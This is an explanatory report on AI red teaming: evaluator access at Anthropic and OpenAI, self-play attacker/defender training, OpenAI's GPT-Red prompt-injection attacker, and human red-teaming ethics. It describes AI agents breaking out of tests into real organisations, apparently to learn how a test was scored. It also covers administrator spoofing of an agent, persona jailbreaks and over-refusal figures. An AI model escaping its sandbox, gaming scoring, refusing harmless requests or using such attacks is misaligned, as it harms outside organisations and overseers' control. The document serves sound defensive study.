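The two companies also wanted more control over publication than their leaders' promises had suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

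On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team had six people.

A separate METR review, which began before the pledge, gives some idea of what such access can produce. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, an awkward finding for a company whose chief executive had just called for slower progress. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He thought publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors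 go faster too. He may be right, but readers still have to take part of the evidence on trust.

#### OpenAI

In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, while two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who saw the dismissals may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

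On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months, mainly to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

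The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can't publish a problem an employee reports unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same article, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

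ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. This arrangement is closer to purple teaming than to an audit. It may well make the models safer sooner, but it gives the public less assurance than an audit would.

#### Who can stop a release?

Critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces financial and staffing ties between the AI industry and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the Forum's standard overlooks recent employment and pending job offers, and can't deal with an evaluator's fear of not being invited back. This concern is more than speculation, because METR and Redwood had described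 a similar worry about the Hugging Face report.

The strength of embedding, like that of purple teaming, is shared knowledge, but the company still decides whether to release a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block dangerous models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later included embedded evaluators among his principles for legislation. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and funding would make it much safer for them to deliver bad news. Under the voluntary arrangements, a company that dislikes a report can still release the model and choose different evaluators next time.

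## Does an AI model defend better if it is also trained to attack?

AI researchers can test this more cleanly than anyone has with students, because they can train copies of the same model with and without practice in attacking. Three projects published in 2026 come close to this comparison, and the researchers in all three report models that resist attacks better than before. None of them settles the question, because the defender also trains against a steady supply of new attacks, which may help it more than playing the attacker does.

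### Two players and a judge

The method is self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by playing against each other, as chess programs have learned by playing themselves. The players can be two language models or a single model that alternates between the roles.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Each round starts with a plain request, either harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, or harmless, such as one for a program that reads public files. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to look more innocent and a harmless one to look more suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request and answers it. Both can reason in private first, so neither sees the other's plan.

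Another model then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. Training makes highly rewarded behavior more likely in later rounds. If the verdicts on harm and on refusal are worth one point each, the defender's main rewards are as follows.

| Request | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
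| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gives a helpful answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, so it wins by getting the defender to give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless request. It also gets a bonus for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

The harmless requests are there to prevent over-refusal. If every request were harmful, a defender could earn the maximum of 2 points a round by refusing everything. When half are harmless, refusing everything earns an average of (2 + 0) / 2 = 1 point, while a defender that can tell the two kinds apart earns 2.

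Over-refusal can be extreme. Liu and colleagues also tested a rival training method on Meta's Llama 3.1, using 250 harmless requests that sound alarming. Such a request might ask how to "kill" a running computer program. The model answered 92% of the requests before the training and only one afterwards, although it had become very good at refusing harmful requests.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

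In symbols, the idealised game is

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)]

Here A is the attacker's strategy for writing prompts, D is the defender's strategy for answering them, x is a prompt, y is the answer, and r is the judge's score, from −1 to 1. A harmful answer scores −1, and a safe one scores zero or more. E means the average over many rounds. The defender tries to maximize the average score, and the attacker tries to minimize it.

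The theorem concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If it answered some prompt harmfully, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the average score at equilibrium could be no better than −1. But the defender could raise the score to at least zero by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

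The proof is correct, but its guarantee is narrow. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the judge scores the answer as safe, so a defender at equilibrium could still give harmful answers that the judge misses.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whereas a language model's answers are partly random. For a defender whose answers vary, the same argument shows only that its average score on each prompt isn't negative. A defender that gave an excellent answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and a harmful answer worth −1 the tenth time would average 0.8, and so meet this condition.

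The game the models actually play has extra rewards, which Liu and colleagues reinterpret as limits on the players' strategies. One of these limits bars the defender from refusing harmless requests. Liu and colleagues say the theorem still applies unchanged, but this limit rules out a defender that refuses everything, so the proof would need a different fallback strategy. The theorem is therefore a reason to try self-play, but only experiments can show how well it works.

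### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with defender-only training, in which the model never attacks. Training on the game alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation, so the researchers also fine-tuned the models on helpful answers that the original models had written. The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B with this added fine-tuning. All rows except the last give attack success rates, the share of harmful test prompts that succeeded.

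| Test | Original model | Defender-only | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised harmful requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised harmful requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, jailbreaks that assign the model a persona without rules | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

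Self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak by about a quarter compared with defender-only training, but it made no difference on DAN. In the three other models that still had their original safety training, self-play did 14% to 18% better on WildJailbreak and very slightly worse on DAN.

This may be because WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training. Its disguised requests probably resemble the attacker's rewrites more than DAN's personas do, so self-play may have mainly prepared the models for the kind of attack they practised against.

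The researchers also tried three automated methods that devise new attacks on the model under test. On Qwen2.5-14B, self-play cut the success rate of one method, PAIR, from 21.8% to 10.8%. But they compared the self-play model only with the original model, so this result doesn't show that self-play beats defender-only training against an attacker that adapts.

Self-play most clearly benefited the attacker. When the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks (214 of 248) used a single tactic, setting the request in a detailed story or context. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 29.8%. An attacker can keep using one successful tactic against an unchanging defender, but in self-play the defender learns to resist it, so the attacker has to find another.

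#### What else differed

The defender-only model trained only on plain requests. In self-play, the attacker rewrote half of the requests, so the self-play model had seen thousands of disguised requests before it was tested on them. A fairer comparison would have trained the defender-only model on a fixed set of disguised requests too. Without that comparison, the results don't show how much of the benefit came from an attacker that keeps learning and how much came from seeing any disguised requests at all.

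Self-play also used 50% more training samples. The extra samples were about as numerous as the attacker's turns, so they may have been practice in attacking rather than defending. If so, they are part of what the experiment was meant to test, but they still made the training longer.

More important for the slogan, Liu and colleagues never compared one model that both attacks and defends with separate attacker and defender models. They used one model to save computer memory and to see whether it could find and correct its own weaknesses.

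Some evidence suggests that the two roles interfere with each other. When Llama 3.1 played the attacker, it refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled cases, while the Qwen models almost never refused. The researchers think that Llama's existing caution carried over into its attacking role. Llama still became a better defender, but it seems to have wasted a quarter of its practice at attacking.

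### The case for separate models

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) think the attacker and defender should not share one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They worry that the opposite aims will get mixed up and that the attacker may stop producing useful attacks, as Llama sometimes did. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when suitably prompted "will necessarily be unsafe" as a defender.

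"Necessarily" is too strong. Writing a harmful request is different from answering one, and after self-play Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to at most 1% of the undisguised requests in two tests. But a user who got such a model into its attacking role would have a ready-made tool for attacking other models. Liu and colleagues take this risk seriously enough to suggest instructions and filters to block the attacking role. (Who should have access to models that can attack is a separate question.)

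Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. They also changed the rewards, because an attacker that gained whenever the defender lost could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker wins by getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The defender's best response to a harmful request is to offer safe information on a related subject, whereas Self-RedTeam rewards a refusal.

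AdvGame's judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually. The answers used for training come from a running average of each model's recent versions, which makes training more stable.

The table shows attack success rates for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, including versions of AdvGame with one part changed.

| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
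|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of recent versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame was far more secure than Self-RedTeam on these tests. PAIR also succeeded less often against AdvGame (7.2% of the time) than against Self-RedTeam (37.2%). AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for unreadable strings of text, but the researchers had designed it to resist attacks in ordinary language.

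The results for Llama were more mixed. AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam on three of the four fixed tests, but on DAN it gave harmful answers 42.0% of the time, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. Both were also over-cautious. The original Llama answered 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Self-RedTeam answered 72.8% and AdvGame 69.9%.

These comparisons don't show that separating the models caused the improvement. Paulus and colleagues allowed each training run up to 48 hours on 16 processors, or 768 processor-hours. Training the same Qwen model with Self-RedTeam took about three hours on four processors of the same type, or 12 processor-hours. AdvGame's judge for the Qwen models was also more than four times as large as Self-RedTeam's.

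The last three rows of the table come from an ablation study, in which researchers change or remove one part of a system at a time to see how much it matters. Training the attacker roughly halved the success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The type of judge and the averaging mattered more. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore seems to come from better training methods, which might have helped a single model playing both roles just as much.

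Paulus and colleagues conclude from their ablations that training a separate attacker, without shared weights, is critical. But the attacker ablation in the table compares an attacker that learns with one that doesn't, and both are separate from the defender, so it doesn't test the effect of sharing weights. Another version of AdvGame, which used the same kind of scoring as Self-RedTeam and a similar learning method, did better than Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, at 22.3%. It differed from Self-RedTeam in its rewards as well as its separate weights, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement.

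### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale, mostly against prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Training the attacker took roughly as much computing power as the reward-based stage of training one of OpenAI's main models.

In a typical round, the defender is doing an ordinary task, such as answering a question by searching the web. GPT-Red can change one thing that the defender reads, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts of its attack on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. The defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and completes the task. Without the second condition, an email assistant could win every round by ignoring all email.

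Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with three kinds of attacker. Defenders became most robust, and improved fastest, when the attacker was learning too. Those trained against attackers that didn't learn did less well, even when the attackers could test their drafts. This is better evidence for self-play than a comparison with plain requests, because all the defenders faced attacks that a model had written.

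The researchers also report, without giving figures, that attackers trained alone did well against the defender they had practised on and worse against others. These attackers were more likely to settle on one kind of attack, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Even in self-play, an attacker with only one opponent often did the same. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders to make it look for each one's particular weaknesses.

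#### Against people and a vending machine

To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest in 2025. They removed the contestants' attacks and had AI models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it couldn't test its drafts, and better when it could. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the contestants or GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of kinds of attack that it would never produce.

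GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. A threat-modelling checklist would have flagged this kind of spoofing.

#### The effect on GPT-5.6

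OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise based on the contest scenarios, which OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red's success rate had fallen steadily from one model to the next, and OpenAI had used earlier versions of it to help train its models since GPT-5.2.

All of these figures come from OpenAI. The models also differ in many ways besides the attacks they trained on, so the company can't credit GPT-Red with the whole improvement. Even a 4% success rate would give an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, although OpenAI ran the exercise without its products' other safeguards. In tests using attacks and tasks that OpenAI had held back because they were harder or different, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks. The company says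 errors in these tests sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

GPT-5.6 had also trained against GPT-Red, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. A harder test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 itself and then measure its success. *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose first author, Milad Nasr, also worked on GPT-Red, argues for this kind of test.

GPT-Red gives little support to the idea that defenders should practise attacking. In the training that Wallace and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks written by another model and was not asked to write any itself. GPT-Red, however, learned to defend before it learned to attack, like the students in New York, because it started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which had already trained to resist earlier versions of the attacker. Nobody tested whether this helped.

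### Fresh attacks or practice at attacking?

To find out what helps a defender, researchers could train copies of one model in three ways, with the same judge, rewards, plain requests and amount of practice at defending:

- **Fixed attacks.** The defender trains on a set of disguised requests that never changes.
- **A separate attacker.** A second model attacks the defender and learns as the defender improves.
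- **Shared weights.** One model plays both roles.

If a defender trained against the separate attacker did better than one trained on the fixed attacks, the gain would come from facing new attacks. If a defender that shared weights with its attacker did better still, the further gain would probably come from having played the attacker.

A model with shared weights might write different attacks than a separate attacker would. Researchers could control for this by training another copy on a recording of all the attacks from the shared-weights run, without having it write any. If the shared-weights model still defended better, the quality of the attacks would be unlikely to explain the difference, although the recorded attacks would not have adapted to the copy's own weaknesses. Researchers should repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same method can give different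 results, and test every defender against new attackers that none of them had faced.

The existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Liu and colleagues compared shared weights with training on plain requests, a weaker baseline than training on fixed attacks. Paulus and colleagues compared separate attackers that learn with ones that don't, as did Wallace and colleagues, and both found that learning attackers produce better defenders. This is fairly good evidence that fresh attacks help. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of playing the attacker. The Llama model that refused to attack suggests that sharing weights can do harm as well as good.

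### What carries over to people

Even a clear win for shared weights would be weak evidence about people. A model can play thousands of rounds in a few hours and get a score after each one. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 starting requests, and no student gets that many exercises with immediate feedback. People also already know what others want and how people deceive each other, so they may learn a lot from a single example or from reading about an attack.

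Someone who practises both attack and defence uses the same brain for both, and we can't copy that person to see how they would have turned out after practising defence alone. Two separate models are more like a red team and a blue team that train against each other. AdvGame and GPT-Red suggest that such a pair can produce a strong defender that has never attacked anything.

The models also learned only a small part of what human defenders do. They learned to recognise hostile text and respond safely, which is closest to what a filter does. None designed a system, decided what an email assistant may do without approval, or found a way to make a whole class of attacks impossible.

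Attackers became repetitive when their opponent never changed, and this is probably the most useful finding for teachers. A class that practises against the same few exercises every year may also become repetitive. Teachers could test this by giving one group of students fixed exercises and another group opponents who keep adapting, without asking either group to attack.

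## What separates a red teamer from a criminal attacker?

Red teamers deliberately use criminals' methods. The American security company Coalfire says its testers "simulate attacks using the same techniques any attacker may use", in a statement that Hanson (2019) reprinted in *Coalfire Comments on Penetration Tests for Iowa Judicial Branch*. You therefore can't tell whether someone is a criminal just by watching them pick a lock or send a malicious email. The difference might lie in the owner's permission, the limits agreed with the owner, the attacker's purpose, the care taken with other people, or what happens to the flaws afterwards.

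### A courthouse at night

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired Coalfire to test the security of its computers and buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, sheriff's deputies answered an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse and found two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, inside.

The two men later sued the county and the sheriff. DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) give their side in *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, a court filing that relies heavily on the officers' body-camera footage. They say they found a door unlocked, locked it, got in anyway, deliberately set off the alarm and waited. They came downstairs with their hands raised and showed a letter of authorisation from court officials. A sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed the job. At 12:54 a deputy told the men they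 could go, but they stayed to chat, and one of the officers asked how a person gets a job like that.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived a few minutes later, told them the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered their arrest for burglary, a felony carrying up to five years in prison. They spent about 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October and dropped them in January 2020, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reported. Six years later the county settled the men's lawsuit for $600,000, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026).

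The prosecutors dropped the charges and the county settled, so neither case ended in a verdict on whether court officials could let anyone into that building at night. The settlement therefore doesn't quite confirm that De Mercurio and Wynn's work was authorised, although they say it does in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026).

The sheriff had raised a reasonable question, whatever one thinks of the arrest. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019) summarises a hearing on the case. The courthouse also held county offices unrelated to the courts, the sheriff's office guarded it, and nobody had told the county about the test. Court officials said they had expected testers to follow an employee through a staff door or sit down at an empty desk. The contract allowed lockpicking, but they had expected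 it to be used on locked rooms that the courts controlled. The contract also provided for their approval of any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and they knew of no request. In their filing, the testers interpret the same contract as allowing entry at night, and add that the court officials didn't want the police to know in advance.

Coalfire had drafted the contract, and no lawyer for the courts had reviewed it. The Associated Press (2019) reported that a law firm the courts hired to investigate found the wording ambiguous but found no deception or ill intent on either side. The firm thought the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties. It couldn't say whether the courts' authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

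The testers had a letter, a written scope and a good purpose, and still went to jail because the people who gave them permission may not have had the authority to give all of it. The same problem can easily arise when testing computers. The owner of an email assistant can let a red team attack the assistant, but can't consent on behalf of the company whose servers it runs on or the people whose emails are in the mailbox.

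Police and county officials told the senators that the secrecy could also have gotten someone hurt, because officers who respond to an alarm assume a crime is in progress. But warning every deputy would have spoiled any test of how they respond. The chief justice, Mark Cady, banned break-ins and entry outside working hours, and required court administrators to consult local officials. A milder remedy would be to tell one senior person, such as the sheriff, but not the deputies.

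### Research that nobody asked for

Suppose a woman notices that a clinic's website has shown her another patient's records. She checks once that it wasn't a fluke, stops, deletes what she saw and tells the clinic privately. Most people would call her helpful, but she had no permission or agreed scope, and in Britain she may have committed a crime.

The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised access to computers and contains no defence for good-faith research. The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) argues that the Act "inadvertently criminalises" research on vulnerabilities. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported that the security minister, Dan Jarvis, had promised to write a defence for such researchers into the law. In February 2026 he told Parliament that any change must not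 undermine law enforcement, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). The government then included the reform in its National Security Bill, Computer Weekly reports. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the government's proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped.

An intruder who gets caught early can also claim to be doing research. A defence limited to people with professional credentials would make that claim harder to use, but it would exclude the woman at the clinic. It seems better to judge people by what they did. Someone who looked at two records and reported them the same day is easy to distinguish from someone who copied ten thousand and reported nothing.

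In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. The policy defines such research as trying to find or fix a flaw, working in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort a system's owner doesn't qualify. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors can still bring charges and companies can still sue.

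#### Safe harbours for AI testing

People who test AI models have less protection, partly because much of their work isn't about security. They might test, for example, whether a model gives worse advice to people with foreign names. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office granted no exemption for AI research. American copyright law probably still forbids researchers to bypass a technical lock for such tests, even in good faith.

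Companies can also close a researcher's account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* contrasts this with ordinary software, where company promises and Justice Department policy protect people who look for flaws. It reports that researchers examined seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

The proposed remedy is a *safe harbour*, a company's public promise not to punish researchers who keep to stated rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* sets out a version in which researchers must preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. The company must then protect them even if their findings embarrass it. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) describes a standard version from HackerOne, a security company. It builds on one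 from 2022 for ordinary software, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

A safe harbour is permission that an owner gives in advance to anyone who behaves well, so the woman at the clinic would have had both permission and a scope without asking. But like the letter in Iowa, it can't authorise access to systems that belong to someone else.

### Security staff who joined a ransomware scheme

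In 2025 American prosecutors charged security professionals with ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. Ryan Goldberg managed responses to break-ins at the security company Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims at DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. They and another negotiator, Angelo Martino, got access to the BlackCat ransomware program in return for 20% of any ransom.

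One victim paid about $1.2 million, which left each of the three men about $320,000. The Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced* adds that they caused the leak of patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to four years in spring 2026.

In July, Martino was sentenced to 70 months in prison. He had also taken money from BlackCat's operators to reveal how much five of his employer's clients were willing to pay, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. This part of his crime is more instructive here because he was entitled to know those figures but used them for a purpose his clients had not intended.

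| Test | Courthouse testers | Woman at the clinic | Ransomware group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | From officials who may not have controlled the whole building | None | None from those they attacked, though Martino could see his clients' secrets |
| Agreed scope | Written but ambiguous | None | Martino ignored the limits of his job |
| Purpose | Finding weaknesses for the courts | Getting a flaw fixed | Money |
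| Care for third parties | No damage to the doors, by their account, but some risk to officers | Looked at as little as possible | Caused a leak of patient data |
| Disclosure | To the courts | To the clinic, privately | To the gang |

A test of permission alone would group the woman at the clinic with the criminals. Purpose gets all three cases right, but only because the table states it as a fact. A prosecutor has to infer purpose from the kinds of facts in the other rows, and people with good intentions can still do harm. Permission remains the best rule for ordinary work because it lets the people at risk decide what risk to take. An attacker without permission should have to show restraint and prompt disclosure before anyone believes their purpose was good.

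### Codes that put the public first

Professional codes are meant to define a tester's duties to clients and others. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, has a code with four canons and tells members to resolve conflicts between them in this order: protect society, act honourably and legally, serve the client, and serve the profession. A tester can break the code by failing clients, as Martino did, or by helping a client hide a flaw that endangers the public.

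Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computing professionals, members should access systems only when authorised "or when compelled by the public good". This permits more than most criminal law does and would excuse some unsolicited research, but any overconfident intruder can believe that the public good compels him.

Neither code can say exactly when to publish a flaw that the owner won't fix. Carlini's question, whether anyone is still able to repair the system, seems a good place to start. (Governments face a harder version, since they may want to use the flaw themselves.)

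### Do defenders want to protect people?

Schneier's distinction between fixing a weakness and profiting from it is hard to apply to bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws. These outsiders profit by getting the weakness fixed.

Money matters a great deal to bug hunters. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked bug hunters to list what mattered to them in this work, then had 159 bug hunters rate each item. Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, while reputation was, surprisingly, among the least important motives.

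People who attack language models give a similar mixture of reasons. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 of them. Curiosity and fun were common motives, alongside concern about what the models might do, professional duties and the company of other testers. The researchers describe the activity as searching for a model's limits without malicious intent.

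These studies included no criminals, so they can't show how defenders' motives differ from attackers'. Their participants also had good reason to describe themselves favorably. But even taken at face value, their answers suggest that a wish to protect others distinguishes defenders less well in practice than in principle. Many good testers want money, puzzles and a chance to learn, and a young criminal might say the same. The two differ in which ways of getting these things they will refuse.

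This is mostly good news for employers, because they can pay red teamers with ordinary morals to do useful work that they enjoy. But employers still have to supervise people who had good intentions when they were hired, as DigitalMint's clients discovered.

### The cost of playing the attacker

A person who tests a chatbot for child safety may have to write as an abuser would and read the chatbot's replies. Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this work can damage testers' mental health in a different way from content moderation, where people mostly see material that others have made. Red teamers have to imagine harmful content and keep asking for it until the model produces it, so when they succeed, they have helped to create what they were hired to prevent.

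The paper treats this as a workplace safety issue and looks for remedies in acting, therapy, war photography and other jobs that make similar demands. An actor who plays a murderer, for example, may have a routine for leaving the role behind after a performance. The comparison is sensible, but it can't show how many red teamers suffer or which remedies work for them.

The distress also complicates the advice to think like an attacker, because attackers who don't care about their victims don't feel it, while conscientious testers may feel it most. A company that rewards testers only for the worst output they can obtain will probably lose some of the people it should most want to keep. Care for third parties should therefore include the testers, who ought at least to be able to refuse a subject and move to another.

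### Should universities teach students to attack?

A university that teaches hundreds of young people to break into systems can't check their characters first, and it may equip a few criminals. Some students with no criminal plans will also test their new skills on a neighbour's network just because they can reach it.

Supporters of such courses reply that the methods are already public, and that administrators use many of the same tools. The ransomware case partly supports them, because Goldberg, Martin and Martino didn't need to write ransomware. They could get it for a share of the proceeds, so keeping the subject out of classrooms would have done little to stop them. The case also supports the critics, because the Justice Department said the men had used their professional skills to commit the crimes.

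Suppose a university teaches 1,000 students to attack, and one of them does $1 million of damage that he wouldn't otherwise have done. To make up for it, each of the other 999 would have to prevent about $1,001 more damage over a career than if they had taken a course on defence instead. Someone who looks after a hospital's computers could easily prevent that much in total, but Mink's experiment left open whether learning to attack helps students prevent any more damage than learning to defend does.

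The risk is easier to justify in an assignment like the one in New York, where students attacked only one another's programs, especially if the machines are isolated. Students also learn about permission and scope by working within those limits, and they are likely to remember this better than a lecture on ethics in the last week.

### When an AI tester leaves the test

In 2026 several AI models broke out of security tests and into real organisations. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

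At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency, which reported the disclosure, attributed the break-ins to misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

Nobody at either company appears to have wanted these break-ins, which makes them different from the ransomware attacks. They are more like the courthouse test, where people authorised a test without controlling everything it could reach. But the testers in Iowa carried a phone number that a sergeant could ring, and they stopped when he arrived. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

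An AI agent's attack is better judged by whether the people running the test had confined the agent to systems they had the right to attack than by its purpose. An agent that breaks into a company to learn how its exam works harms the company as much as one that is after money. Asking whether the agent is a criminal hardly helps either, since no court can jail it. A human tester who finds a contract vague may telephone before going ahead, but an AI tester needs a network that doesn't connect to anyone else's and monitoring that would reveal a failure within minutes.

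### Should defenders teach AI agents to hack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that good defenders must think like attackers. They reason that a break-in that takes an expert weeks is worth attempting only against a rich target, which has protected everyone else. AI agents could remove that protection by making each attempt very cheap.

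Suppose an attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labour and a success brings in $10,000. An attacker then needs to succeed half the time to break even. If an agent can make the attempt for $5, one success in 2,000 is enough. An agent that fails nearly every time can therefore still make a profit, and small targets such as a dentist's booking system become worth attacking.

The next step in the argument is that AI developers' safeguards won't prevent this. Refusals and filters don't bind a criminal who runs a model on his own computers, because he can remove them with a little retraining. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own, to find out which flaws are exploitable before criminals do. They propose three safeguards:

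- Developers would test each version's ability to attack and restrict it accordingly.
- The agents would work only in *cyber ranges*, isolated copies of real systems in which every action is logged.
- What the agents find would go into patches, tests and separate defensive agents, and only these would leave the range.

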